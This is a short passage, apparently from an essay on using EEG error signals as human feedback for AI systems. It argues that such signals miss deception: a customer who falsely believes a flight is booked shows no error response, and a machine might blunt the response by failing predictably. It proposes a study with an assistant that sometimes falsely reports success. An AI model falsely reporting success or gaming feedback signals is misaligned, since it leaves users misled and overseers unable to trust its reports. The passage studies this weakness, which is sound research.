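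A customer who wrongly believes the flight is booked has perceived no error, so there is no reason to expect an error potential until the customer learns the truth. The signal also wouldn't protect Bob, because his changed reactions are sincere. The response may partly reflect surprise, so a machine might also weaken it by failing predictably.

The robot experiments described earlier don't settle the question. In the live study by Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, the robot moved in full view, so it couldn't hide a mistake. The later simulations replayed old recordings, so the simulated arm couldn't mislead anyone.

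A direct test could use an assistant that sometimes falsely reports success. Researchers would record people's EEG and ratings after each report, and again when people learned the truth. They would also need a condition in which people notice the failure but feel some pressure to be polite. EEG would be useful in that condition if it revealed errors that the ratings concealed. If it showed no sign of error after false reports that people believed, it would have the same weakness as a thumbs-up.
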